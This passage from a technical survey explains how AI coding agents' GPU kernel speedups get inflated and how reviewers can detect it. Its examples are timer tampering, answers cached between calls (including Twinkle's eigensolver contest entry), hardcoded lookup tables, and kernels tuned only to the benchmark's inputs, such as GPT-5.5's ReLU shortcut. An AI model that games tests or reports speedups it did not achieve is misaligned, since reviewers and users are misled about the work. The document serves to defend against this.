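The latest version of the paper gives a mean speedup of 3.12×, a median of 1.42× and a maximum of 120×. It also still contains a table with earlier results for each of KernelBench's three levels, which together average 17.6×. These are the two sets of results on an Nvidia A100:

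| Level | Mean, earlier | Mean, corrected | Median, earlier | Median, corrected | Maximum, earlier | Maximum, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single operations) | 12.3× | 2.78× | 1.65× | 1.28× | 166× | 65.8× |
| 2 (chains of operations) | 6.39× | 3.55× | 1.61× | 1.39× | 111× | 120× |
| 3 (whole networks) | 50.8× | 2.96× | 2.66× | 1.94× | 449× | 24.9× |

The mean for whole networks fell by a factor of 17, while the medians fell by only 14% to 27%, so the earlier medians were fairly close to the corrected ones.

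The fixes did not remove gains that come from a poor task or baseline. DeepReinforce describes a 64× speedup on multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a task where Sakana's system had already achieved 51× because the PyTorch version was wasteful. The 120× kernel skips the whole calculation when one of the task's settings is zero. The top kernels on Levels 1 and 2 alone contribute 0.74 to the overall mean of 3.12.

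Li and colleagues also added CUDA graphs to the baseline on the 229 tasks where they could. The median speedup over that baseline is 1.20×, and at least a quarter of the kernels are slower than it. This agrees with the outside user's results, although those cover only five tasks, which is too few to confirm an average.

The team also changed its training method to cap the adjusted reward for any one attempt at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For example, if one fake passes among 16 attempts with an adjusted reward of 3.9, the cap cuts that reward to 1.5, so training still reinforces the fake, but less strongly.

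### Answers saved from an earlier call

Most harnesses run a kernel many times on the same input, first to check its answer and then to time it. A kernel that stores its answer on the first call can return the stored copy on every later call. This works only if the harness repeats the input in a way the kernel can recognise.

Some of CUDA-L1's code recognised inputs by their memory address. If a new input was stored at an address the code had already seen, the code returned the earlier input's answer. The correctness check should have rejected these old answers, but a few passed because they were close enough to the right ones. METR had foreseen this problem and removed tasks whose outputs hardly vary between random inputs, or changed the network's weights between tests so that an old answer would no longer match.

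Lin and colleagues copy the inputs before every timed run and shift their addresses by 256 bytes, so a program can't recognise them by address. They also check correctness on several random inputs, which catches code that does the work properly once and then skips it. But a copy has the same contents, so a program that recognises inputs by their values could still return a stored answer. To catch this, they rely mainly on a language model that reads the code.

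### An eigensolver that never ran

In July 2026 an entry of this kind took first place in a contest held by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. The task was eigendecomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix only stretches and how much it stretches each one. The contest ranked entries by the geometric mean of their times on 13 workloads, run on an Nvidia B200.

*The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* explains how the entry worked. Its author, Twinkle, is an AI agent that wrote the code for its owner, the programmer Matt Suiche. The entry was listed at 1.203 milliseconds, and second place at 7.100. The agent's best genuine solver took 29.932 milliseconds, about 25 times the entry's listed time.

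The contest's harness generated each set of matrices once, ran the entry on a copy and checked the answer, all before starting the timer. It then timed the entry on the same matrices in the same process. On the first call, the entry solved the problem and stored the answer under a fingerprint made from the input's size and 256 of its values. On the timed calls, it recalculated the fingerprint and returned the stored answer. The harness cleared the GPU's cache between runs, but that doesn't delete data that a program has saved.

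Reading the largest set of matrices and writing the result moves about 1.3 gigabytes, which the B200's memory can transfer in 0.17 milliseconds. The 1.2-millisecond time would therefore have passed a check based on memory bandwidth alone.

The account comes from the agent itself, and nobody independent appears to have confirmed it, but its figures fit together. The genuine solver's times on the 13 workloads have a geometric mean of about 29.8 milliseconds, close to the stated 29.932. The largest answer would take up 640 mebibytes, which fits in the stated 900-mebibyte cache. Twinkle calls the entry about seven times faster than second place, though the listed times give 5.9. The cached entry has since left the ranking, and Suiche's remaining entry was in 27th place at the time of writing, at 39.98 milliseconds.

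Twinkle proposes using each timed input only once and never showing it to the program beforehand. If the harness repeated an input, even a secret one, the first timed call would fill the cache for the rest. For the largest workload, 150 different inputs would take up about 100 gigabytes, so a harness may have to generate them between timed runs.

A reviewer who can't change the harness that much can still look for signs of caching, such as a first call that is far slower than later ones or a lot of memory still in use after a call finishes. The reviewer can also test with more distinct inputs than the cache can hold answers for. In this case, two inputs would have been enough for the largest workload, since the cache had room for only one answer of that size.

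### A memoised function on an ordinary processor

Memoisation means storing a function's results and looking them up when the same input returns. In an invented example, a function takes 2 milliseconds to find the shortest route between two towns. The memoised version first looks in a table of stored routes, which takes 0.001 milliseconds. If the route isn't there, it calculates the route as before and takes another 0.001 milliseconds to store it.

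| Test of the new version | Time per call | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 identical calls after an untimed warm-up | 0.001 ms | 2,000× |
| 1,000 identical calls without a warm-up | 0.003 ms | 666× |
| 1,000 calls with different towns | 2.002 ms | 0.999× |
| Calls of which 60% repeat an earlier one | 0.801 ms | 2.5× |

The function calculates routes no faster than before, and it is very slightly slower on new inputs. A warm-up normally makes timing more reliable, but here it triples this error because it moves the only real calculation outside the timed interval.

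The last row shows why caching can still be a good optimisation. If a share h of the calls repeat earlier ones and looking up an answer takes almost no time, the speedup is about 1/(1 − h). A route service with 90% repeated requests would run about ten times as fast for its users. Anyone claiming such a speedup should measure h on a record of real requests and report times for new and repeated inputs separately, as Twinkle recommends.

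The cache must also return the right answer. A stored route becomes wrong when a road closes, so the program needs a way to discard old entries. The cache must tell different inputs apart. Twinkle's fingerprint used only 256 values, so the cache would have returned the same answer for two different matrices that agreed on those values. Anyone claiming a speedup should also report how much memory the stored answers take up.

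Programs can reasonably keep other things between calls. Twinkle's genuine solver kept its working memory and its connection to Nvidia's maths library, as any long-running service would. Neither contained any part of an answer, so the solver still had to do the full calculation for each new matrix.

### Altered timing functions

The most direct way to report a false time is to tamper with the timer. Python lets a running program replace one function with another, so a candidate that runs in the same process as the harness can replace the function that reads the GPU's timer with one that returns a smaller number. The candidate may still do all its work and return a correct answer, so it can pass the correctness check.

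When work is hidden from the timer, the reported time disagrees with any other clock. A kernel that supposedly takes 0.1 milliseconds should finish 10,000 runs in about a second, plus some overhead. If they take a minute, the reported time is wrong. A reviewer can also time the candidate from a separate process, whose clock the candidate can't change. Lin and colleagues instead compare the memory addresses of the critical timing functions before and after the candidate runs. If an address changes, something has replaced the function.

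### How often SOL-ExecBench found each exploit

Lin and colleagues flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of all those from Nvidia's agents, which implies a total of about 4,060. The last row below is calculated by subtraction, assuming they counted each submission under only one type.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share | Main defence | Cost or weakness of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances | May reject acceptable rounding |
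| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Compare function addresses | Covers only the functions on its list |
| Work in unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% | Forbid extra streams | Shuts out honest code that needs them |
| Cached output | 67 | 1.6% | Copied inputs, shifting addresses, model judge | Only the judge can catch caching by value |
| Forked tasks, background threads and code that works only once | 29 | 0.7% | Model judge, thread monitoring, repeated random tests | Honest code may also use threads |

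Reduced precision is a correctness problem, because the timer accurately records the lower-precision work. The other types account for 330 submissions, about 8% of the total. Lin and colleagues give no separate count for lazy evaluation.

The 2.5% for streams and CUDA-L1's 32.8% measure different things. Li and colleagues counted the implementations produced by a training process that had rewarded the loophole. Lin and colleagues counted all submissions to a harness that rejected the loophole when it was detected. Their figures also omit any exploit that nobody noticed, and may include legitimate code that the model judge wrongly flagged.

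The ban on streams may also prevent a submission from reproducing everything in a compiled baseline, because PyTorch's compiler can use streams itself. Lin and colleagues accept this because large language-model kernels usually gain little from several streams. Waiting for the GPU to finish all its work before recording the end marker would allow legitimate uses of streams, but it adds a little time. If it adds 10 microseconds, a 5-millisecond kernel appears 0.2% slower, while a 10-microsecond kernel appears to take twice as long.

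The harness also relies on PyTorch to manage GPU memory. PyTorch holds on to freed memory, so a kernel that manages its own may run short on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory.

Some submissions included precompiled machine code stored as text, which is hard for people and models to read. Lin and colleagues therefore use both the judge and tests that run the code, and a person reviews any solution before it becomes a new baseline.

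### Timing from outside the program

Reviewers who don't know which exploit to look for can run one test that covers all four. They start the old and new versions in separate processes and give both the same series of inputs, each used only once. The test reads and checks every output, and a clock in a third process measures the total time. Reading the outputs forces any delayed work to finish, new inputs make stored answers useless, and the program can't alter a clock in another process.

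The time spent starting the program and compiling its code would distort a single total running time. To remove it, the tester can time 100 calls in one process and 1,100 in another, then divide the difference between the two totals by 1,000 to get the time per call.

This test adds the same overhead to both versions, so it understates the speedup, but the time saved per call should stay the same. Take a claim that a function went from 10 milliseconds to 0.1, in a test where reading and checking the output adds 1 millisecond:

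| | Old version | New version | Saved per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| As claimed | 10 ms | 0.1 ms | 9.9 ms |
| Outside clock, if the claim is true | 11 ms | 1.1 ms | 9.9 ms |
| Outside clock, if the work was hidden | 11 ms | 11 ms | 0 ms |

The test works less well on very short kernels. If a new kernel saves 5 microseconds and the overhead varies by 20 microseconds from call to call, the average saving over 1,000 pairs of calls still has a typical error of about 0.9 microseconds (20 × √2/√1,000). That is precise enough to confirm that the kernel saves time, but not to tell a saving of 5 microseconds from one of 4.

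## Hardcoded answers and code tuned to the benchmark's inputs

Code can be fast only on the benchmark's inputs even if it does all its work inside the timed interval and saves nothing between calls. The crudest such code contains the expected answers. Subtler code has a shortcut that works only on the test data, a fast branch for the exact input size tested, or an algorithm that suits the test data's distribution. To expose these, a reviewer needs held-out tests, which use inputs or settings the agent never saw and got no feedback on.

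### Lookup tables of expected outputs

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an agent that used a lookup table in a compiler-building task. The agent had the test programs and gcc, an established compiler that the task needed for its final steps. It ran gcc on the programs and stored the results in a table. The task's designers had foreseen this and also graded each build on altered copies of the programs, but the copies differed only in names and spacing. The agent's code removed those differences before each lookup, so it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

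Deeper changes, such as writing constants in another form or adding redundant brackets, made 98.6% of the lookups fail. Generating new programs for every build fixes the problem completely. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, does this for its optimisation tasks by creating the inputs at grading time. Some of its other tasks use official test suites that anyone can download, so it also changes details in those tests, such as account balances, so that the correct answers are different.

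The simplest hardcoded answer is a single constant. Zhang and colleagues' study excluded three KernelBench problems whose correct output is always zero. On these, GPT-5.5 returned zeros and scored speedups of 34×, 71× and 235×. In one problem, the network reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts that number's mean, which leaves zero. Held-out inputs can't expose the shortcut because zero is always correct, so the fault lies in the task. The remedy is to screen tasks first, as Lange and colleagues did.

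### A ReLU kernel that returned its input

KernelBench's ReLU problem, which asks for negative numbers to be replaced with zero, led to a shortcut that is correct only on the test data. The benchmark tests each kernel on a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the prompt shows the model the code that generates the matrix. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel with three steps:

1. Check whether the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as in the benchmark.
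2. If it does, return the input unchanged.
3. Otherwise, run a genuine ReLU kernel.

The test matrix has no negative numbers, so the correct output is identical to the input. The kernel simply returns the input, which takes almost no time, and it scored a 374× speedup, the highest that Zhang and colleagues saw.

| Test | What the kernel does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, new random numbers from 0 to 1 | Returns the input | Correct |
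| Different size, numbers from 0 to 1 | Runs the genuine ReLU | Correct |
| Different size, negated numbers | Runs the genuine ReLU | Correct |
| Same size, negated numbers | Returns the input | Wrong |

Running more random tests from the same range never catches the shortcut. Each test already contains 1.6 billion numbers, but they are all between 0 and 1, so none are negative. Changing the size doesn't help either, because the kernel computes the answer properly at other sizes. Negating the numbers at the original size exposes the shortcut, because the right answer is zero everywhere but the kernel returns the negative numbers unchanged.

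Timing the kernel at a different size would also have exposed the problem, because it would have shown the speedup of the genuine ReLU instead of 374×. The H200's memory bandwidth rules out the 374× figure too. Reading and writing the matrix moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, so a true 374× speedup would require a baseline of about a second.

### Four hidden distributions

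Zhang and colleagues test every kernel on four versions of the benchmark's inputs, all at the original size:

| Inputs multiplied by | Errors it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic errors, as in the original test |
| 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that build up in large sums |
| 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| −1 | Shortcuts that need positive inputs |

The input transformations, which include negation and two scalings, change only floating-point inputs and leave zeros as zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. Negation exposed the most failures. One of the two scalings also caught about 30% of the failures negation exposed.

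A fixed set of input transformations can miss code tuned to the benchmark's inputs. In one problem, a kernel must multiply together the 32,768 numbers in a row, recording the product at each step. Numbers between 0 and 1 typically shrink the product by a factor of 2.7 per step, so after roughly 100 steps it is too small for the number format and becomes exactly zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stops there, leaves the rest of the row at zero and runs 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Negating the inputs or multiplying them by 0.01 doesn't expose this shortcut, because the product reaches zero just as soon or sooner. Multiplying them by 3 makes the product grow, but PyTorch's own answer then overflows, and Zhang and colleagues appear to have dropped that test for this problem.

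They count the kernel as a hack, but as printed it gives the right answer for all finite numbers, because a product that has reached zero stays zero. Only its speed depends on the test data. On numbers very close to 1, the kernel would work through each whole row, and a reviewer would notice the slowdown only by timing it on such numbers.

Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt for this problem and three others where a shortcut had passed the hidden tests, then had the models write new kernels. None of the four shortcuts reappeared. But removing the inputs also hid their exact sizes, which a model needs for legitimate tuning.

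### How a search produces fingerprints

Fingerprinting means writing code that depends on features identifying the benchmark's configuration and is fast, or correct, only in that configuration. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied how often models do this without being asked. The study tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ten scientific and twelve cryptographic tasks, using an Apple M1 Pro chip.

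The search was a simple evolutionary loop. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model rewrote the best kernel so far and the harness tested the result, usually on three configurations such as three input sizes. The loop kept the new version if it scored higher. The model received the speed and correctness results for each tested configuration. After the last round, the harness ran the best kernel on a held-out configuration. The cryptographic tasks explicitly required code that reads its settings at run time and works for any of them.

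Of the 65 searches that finished, 53 produced a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the tested configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels (30%) gave wrong answers or fell below 1.05×. If the searches were independent, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 44%.

Gallego describes four ways in which a winner can mislead, plus a harmless one:

| What went wrong | Winners | Example | Speedup on tested settings | Speedup on held-out setting |
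|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested branch is tuned | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| The untested branch is wrong | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, LogUp | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
| A branch targets a leaked held-out setting | 4 (all passed) | GPT-5.5, Kyber | 3.92× | 4.08× |
| The algorithm suits only the test data's statistics | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sums | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The held-out setting leaves no room for a gain | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Goldilocks transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

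Sumcheck, a step in a cryptographic proof, multiplies d tables of numbers. All the tested configurations had d = 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a carefully arranged branch for that value, which it called "the benchmark case", and a general branch for everything else. On the held-out test, which had d = 3, the general branch was slower than the original kernel. GPT-5.5 similarly sped up a Fourier transform by 2.95× at the tested sizes but left a fallback whose work grows with the square of the length. At the held-out size, its kernel ran at 0.23× the original speed.

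Code can be tuned to a benchmark's inputs without containing a branch that checks for them, so a text search for suspicious conditions would not find it. For example, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table of intermediate results. In the tested configuration, which used three copies of the routine per thread, the new code ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration used fifteen copies, which no longer fitted in the chip's registers (its fastest storage), and the new code ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

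The LogUp task can use either of two prime numbers, but the search tested only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's branch for the other prime contained a constant of about nine billion that was off by five. GPT-5.5 got the same constant right, and its speedup was 46.0× on the tested settings and 27.2× on the held-out setting.

**Test-data statistics.** The bucket task adds each of thousands of points to one of 65,536 running totals, and Gemini's kernel gave each total to a single worker. With evenly spread test data, most totals receive at most one point. The held-out data sent about 38% of the points to one total, so for 16,384 points, one worker has to make about 6,200 additions in sequence while most of the others do almost nothing. The answers are still correct, and a user whose data are evenly spread would still get the 6.87× speedup.

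In the two harmless failures, the memory was already close to its maximum speed on the held-out configuration, so neither the old kernel nor the new one could go faster. The new kernels are sound, but users with that input size gain nothing from them.

Language models graded the cases, and the classes they assigned are less certain than the speedups. A second model, without access to the first one's grades, assigned the same class in 15 of 21 cases. The two models matched in 18 of 21 on whether the case was gamed or benign.

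A clean result from one search is weak evidence that the next will be clean. Gallego also repeated three of Opus 4.7's searches. One again produced a kernel that worked equally well on the held-out setting. The sumcheck search produced a different fingerprint with nearly the same held-out speed, 0.89×, and the multiplication search found no improvement. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports similar variation between search programs on ALE-Bench. On one problem, one program's solution gained 1,606 rating points on private tests, while another's lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

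### When the model knows the held-out test

The table has a third row because three task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake. The description for Kyber, an encryption standard, listed two possible values for the modulus. The search tested one value, and the held-out test used the other. GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each, so the held-out test no longer measured whether the code worked on settings the model hadn't anticipated.

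Gallego then ran new searches on these three tasks with all three models, both with and without the revealing text. Four of the nine winners from searches with the text had a branch written for the held-out setting, compared with one of the nine from searches without it. In that one case, GPT-5.5 could have known the value from a public standard. The winner passed the held-out test in seven of the nine searches with the text and eight of the nine without it.

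Gallego argues that the leak had hidden a real failure, because GPT-5.5's held-out speedup on Kyber fell from 2.31× to 0.68× once the text was gone. The other results for the task make this hard to accept:

| Model | Held-out speedup, first search with the text | New search with the text | New search without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21× | Wrong answer | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96× | 0.54× | 2.17× |
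| GPT-5.5 | 4.08× | 2.31× | 0.68× |

Two searches with the same text can differ as much as searches with and without it. In the new searches, the other two models did better without the text. The experiment supports the claim that models write code for settings they know about, but it is too small to show how much that changes held-out speed.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tested a broader leak by showing three optimising systems the evaluator's source code. On a signal-processing task, this raised the average visible score by 0.093, but the average score on new kinds of signal by only 0.009. One system gained 0.066 on the new signals, and the other two each lost 0.020. Seeing the evaluator can help a system understand the task, but most of the visible gain did not carry over to the new signals. Each average comes from three runs per system and setting.

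### How feedback inflates a score

Gallego also gives an upper limit on how much a search can inflate its score. Suppose the score is an average over N test configurations and lies between 0 and 1, and the search receives k bits of feedback, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is this version better than the last?".

With k bits, there are at most 2^k possible feedback histories, so the search in effect chooses from a fixed list of roughly that many programs. Any one program is unlikely to score far above its true average by luck, but the luckiest on a long list may. Each extra bit doubles the list, while the chance of a large lucky error shrinks exponentially as N grows. Balancing the two gives, with 95% confidence,

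measured score − true score ≤ √((0.69 × (k + 1) + 3.0) / 2N)

The possible inflation therefore grows roughly as √(k/N). Ten yes-or-no answers on three configurations give a limit of 1.33, which guarantees nothing because the score can't exceed 1. The table shows how many configurations would limit the inflation to 0.1. The first row applies the same reasoning to a single finished program.

| Feedback from these tests during the search | Configurations needed |
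|---|---|
| None (new tests, used once) | 150 |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | about 530 |
| Full timings from ten rounds on three configurations (1,920 bits) | about 67,000 |

Most searches will stay well below this worst case, but Gallego proves that a search can inflate a score at the same √(k/N) rate if its programs can recognise the configuration they are running on. Suppose a test set has 48 configurations drawn at random from 12 equally common kinds. By chance, some kinds will appear more often than others. The search takes the kinds in pairs and uses one bit of feedback for each pair to learn which kind is more frequent in the test set. It then makes the program fast on that kind and slow on the other. The gains and losses cancel over all possible inputs, but the test set contains more of the gains. In a simulation, six bits raised the score by about 14 points out of 100.

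The limit assumes that the test configurations are drawn independently and at random from the inputs that matter, and that the agent learns about them only through the counted feedback. Gallego's own suites violate the first assumption because the designer chose the configurations, and there are few enough that a kernel can have a separate branch for each. The second assumption fails if the agent can read the test files.

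Branching on exact values stops helping when the held-out setting is drawn at random from a large enough range. If 100,000 sizes are equally likely, a kernel with 128 special cases covers 0.13% of them. Random sizes don't protect against code tuned to a whole range of sizes or to one distribution of data, as in the bucket task.

### Legitimate specialisation

Code tuned to a stated range of inputs can be good engineering. Zhang and colleagues defend a GPT-5.5 kernel with a loop fixed at 64 steps, one for each channel in a neural network layer. The fixed count lets the compiler write out every step and keep the intermediate values in registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. They keep the sizes fixed in their hidden tests to allow this kind of tuning.

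But the same kernel would silently skip half the channels of a layer with 128. It should check the number of channels and, above 64, either call a general version or stop with an error. The check takes almost no time, and without it the kernel is safe only for users who know about the limit.

The ReLU kernel had a check and a correct fallback, but it was still illegitimate because it checked the input's size, while the shortcut's correctness depended on the numbers' signs. A check has to test the condition that makes the shortcut correct. A ReLU kernel that first looked for negative numbers would have to read the whole matrix and could skip only writing the output, so its speedup over a well-written ReLU would be at most about 2×.

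The developer should also report the speed of each branch. The sumcheck kernel was 8.14 times as fast on the tested settings and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. If a share p of a user's old running time goes on calls like the tested ones and the rest on calls like the held-out one, then

overall speedup = 1 / (p/8.14 + (1 − p)/0.90)

The user gains if p is above about 11%. For someone who only uses d = 2, the branch is a good optimisation. It is misleading only if the developer claims an 8× speedup for all values of d.

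In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the benchmark's data with equivalent data and checking that the optimisation keeps a similar gain. On a task that solves systems of equations, two agents built on different models independently found the same way to synthesise the expected answer. Cui and colleagues discarded such results and reran the affected tasks under stricter rules. Tuning to one fixed workload can be sound when the user will run nothing else, so they also state in the task description that the gain must generalise.

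### Choosing held-out tests and keeping them secret

The cases above suggest a procedure for a reviewer who can run the code:

1. **Write down the range the claim covers.** This includes sizes, number formats, settings and the distribution of values, preferably taken from real use. A failure outside the range doesn't refute the claim, provided the code refuses such inputs or handles them correctly.
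2. **List what the agent could see.** The list should cover the prompt, the input generator, the test files, every result the harness returned, and any tool that can produce right answers, as gcc did. It should also include public standards, because a model may know their usual settings without being told.
3. **Keep the benchmark's exact size and change the values.** Random sizes would almost never trigger a check like the one in the ReLU kernel. Negative numbers, very large and very small ones, and values close to 1 all belong here.
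4. **Change the size and the settings.** Sizes should fall between the usual powers of two. GPT-5.5's kernel for one physics simulation had special branches for grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide, and a width of 1,536 exposed it. Irregular sizes also reveal ordinary bugs, including a family that never failed on regular sizes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026).
5. **Change the distribution of the data.** If the benchmark's data are evenly spread, the reviewer should also try data in which a few values dominate.
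6. **Time the old and new versions on every held-out input.** Eight of Gallego's nine kernels with only the tested branch tuned gave correct held-out answers but ran slower than the original, so a correctness test alone would have passed them.
7. **Run some useless programs through the harness.** One can return its input, another zeros and another nothing. If any of them passes, the tests are too weak.

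The number of tests needed depends on how rare a failure the reviewer wants to find. If the new code is slow or wrong on 10% of the stated range, 12 random inputs will miss the problem 28% of the time (0.9^12), and it takes 29 inputs to bring that below 5%. Finding rarer failures requires deliberately chosen inputs, such as ones of the benchmark's exact size.

Results for different inputs should stay separate, because an average can hide a slowdown. For this reason, *SWE-Opt* (2026) criticises benchmarks that combine different inputs into one score. In Gallego's study, Opus 4.7 won on the same physics simulation with an average speedup of 1.13× over three grid sizes, although its kernel ran at 0.96× on the two larger ones. Its speedup on the smallest grid must have been about 1.57×.

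The harness can keep the tests secret by generating them after the agent has submitted its final code, from a random seed that the agent can't read. The agent's program should run under a user account with no access to the expected answers. Budanaz and colleagues use two secret seeds in HPCAgent-Bench. One generates inputs for the scores that the agent sees while it works, and the other generates different inputs for the final grade. They recommend allowing unlimited scoring but only one final submission. If a reviewer tells the agent that a final test failed and asks for another attempt, the next version needs a new seed because the agent has received feedback from that test.

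## Semantic errors and tests with changed inputs

Optimised code can compute something different from the original even when it contains no shortcut aimed at the benchmark. Engineers call this a semantic error. Some semantic errors produce the speedup, for instance by skipping a step. Others are introduced by accident during rewriting and barely affect speed, so a plausible running time doesn't rule them out.

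### How faster code changes the answer

Most of these errors come from a few kinds of change, many of which save time. In the table, NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point value for an undefined result. A non-contiguous array is one whose numbers aren't stored in memory in their logical order, for example after a transpose.

| Change | Before | After | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | Adding 10,000 ones in 32 bits gives 10,000 | In 16 bits the total sticks at 2,048 | Long sums |
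| Unstable formula | Variance from deviations around the mean | Mean of the squares minus the squared mean | Large numbers close together |
| Missing synchronisation | Threads write, wait for each other, then read | Threads write, then read | Repeated runs, sometimes |
| Stale cache | Rearranges the weights on every call | Rearranges them once and keeps the result | New weights after the first call |
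| Dropped check | Stops if an index is out of range | Reads whatever is in memory there | An invalid index |
| Changed order | ReLU(x) + 3, which is 3 for x = −2 | ReLU(x + 3), which is 1 | Negative numbers |
| Overwritten input | Writes the result to new memory | Writes the result over the input | A caller that uses the input again |
| Empty input | Returns 0 for an empty list | Divides 0 by 0 | An empty list |
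| Huge values | Softmax subtracts the largest entry first | Softmax takes exponentials directly | Entries above 88 in 32 bits |
| NaN | Passes NaN through | "x if x > 0, otherwise 0" turns NaN into 0 | A NaN in the input |
| Non-contiguous input | Follows the array's stated layout | Reads memory in order | A transposed matrix |

The second variance formula is correct algebra and needs only one pass over the data, because the program can add up the numbers and their squares together. It fails when rounding removes the small difference between two large results. Take 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002 in float32, where representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart:

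1. The squares are 100,000,000, 100,020,001 and 100,040,004, which round to 100,000,000, 100,020,000 and 100,040,000.
2. The mean of the rounded squares is 100,020,000.
3. The mean of the numbers is 10,001. Its square is 100,020,001, which also rounds to 100,020,000.
4. The difference is 0, but the true variance is 2/3.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from each number and divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant, often 0.00001. It should turn 10,002 into 1.22, but if the variance is computed as 0, it gives 316. If the compiler merges the last multiplication and subtraction into one instruction, it skips rounding the product. The variance then comes out as −1 and the result is NaN. Random test inputs between 0 and 1 don't reveal either error, because their mean is about as small as their spread.

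A test harness can hide the fact that code overwrites its input. SOL-ExecBench makes a fresh copy of the input for every timed run, which replaces the overwritten one before anyone notices the change. A tester should therefore compare the input before and after the call.

Stale caches can also go undetected in many tests. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a CUDA-L1 kernel for a task whose answer is always zero. Its first run changed the code shared by all copies of the network so that each copy returned its own stored answer. A second copy had not stored an answer yet, so it returned nothing. The paper's automated audit gave no verdict on this kernel because the task's answer is constant, but a separate rerun found the error.

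### A 104× kernel that read uninitialised memory

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an error that passed the company's checks twice. Its agent had merged three steps of a KernelBench task into one kernel: a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random values to zero during training) and a softmax. The harness timed the kernel at 0.020 milliseconds, a 104.89× speedup.

The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory for each group of threads, 256 more than AMD's MI300X chip provides. The installed version of AMD's software launched it anyway, and part of the kernel then read and wrote uninitialised memory. The output was garbage, but it matched the reference within the tolerance of 0.001.

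A hardware-limit calculation would have ruled out the claim. The multiplication alone needs about 69 billion operations, and doing them in 0.020 milliseconds would require about 21 times the chip's peak 32-bit rate of roughly 163 trillion operations per second. (Wafer's figure of roughly 1,000 times is too high.) The team became suspicious of the speed and retested the kernel by hand with its existing checks, but the kernel passed again.

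Wafer then added a test that runs the kernel several times with the same input and random seed, and requires bit-for-bit identical outputs. The garbage changed from run to run, so the kernel failed the test. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching.

Repeated runs can also reveal missing synchronisation and errors in data kept between calls. One kernel in the study by Li, Song and colleagues was correct on the first call but wrong on the second and third, with errors of up to 17.8 times the correct value. Most harnesses already run a kernel many times to time it, so this check only requires them to keep and compare the outputs.

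The test can give false alarms. Some correct GPU kernels let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which changes the last digits of the result. Differences of that size are harmless if the user doesn't need exact repeatability.

It can also miss errors, because uninitialised memory may hold the same contents every time. In the worst case, as with the Sakana kernels, that memory holds the reference's correct answer. Baronio and colleagues prevented this in their own harness by running the new kernel before the reference.

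### Setting a tolerance

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, since rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. Most harnesses therefore accept an output if

|output − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

The absolute part of the tolerance can be much larger than the outputs being checked. The softmax in Wafer's task produces 16,384 entries that sum to 1, so the average entry is about 0.00006. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 is about 16 times as large. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass unless some entry of the correct answer exceeded about 0.001.

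A better approach is to measure how much the trusted program's own rounding affects its output. Li, Song and colleagues do this separately for each test input:

1. Run the reference in float32 and again in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise.
2. Calculate the absolute and relative differences between the two outputs, entry by entry, and take the 99th percentile of each.
3. Multiply both by four to get the tolerances, with minimums of 10⁻⁸ (absolute) and 10⁻⁵ (relative).
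4. If the relative tolerance would exceed 10⁻³, give no verdict, because the reference is itself too imprecise.

Suppose the 99th percentiles for the softmax are 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Four times each value is below its minimum, so the minimums apply. An entry of 0.00006 can then be off by at most about 10⁻⁸, or 0.02% of its value, so the garbage would fail.

A tighter tolerance catches more errors but also rejects more correct code. Li, Song and colleagues ran several existing checking programs on kernels from CUDA-L1 and Sakana's system, and compared the verdicts with those of their own audit. As the team set them up, the three programs below mostly just compare float32 outputs on five random inputs, so they differ mainly in tolerance. The last column is calculated by subtracting the published counts.

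| Checking program | Absolute and relative tolerance | Accepted kernels with wrong output | Sound kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 0 of 96 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 4.1% | 8 of 96 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 12 of 96 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 more than halved the share of wrong kernels among those accepted. Tightening it one step further rejected four more good kernels with almost no benefit, so finding the remaining errors requires different inputs.

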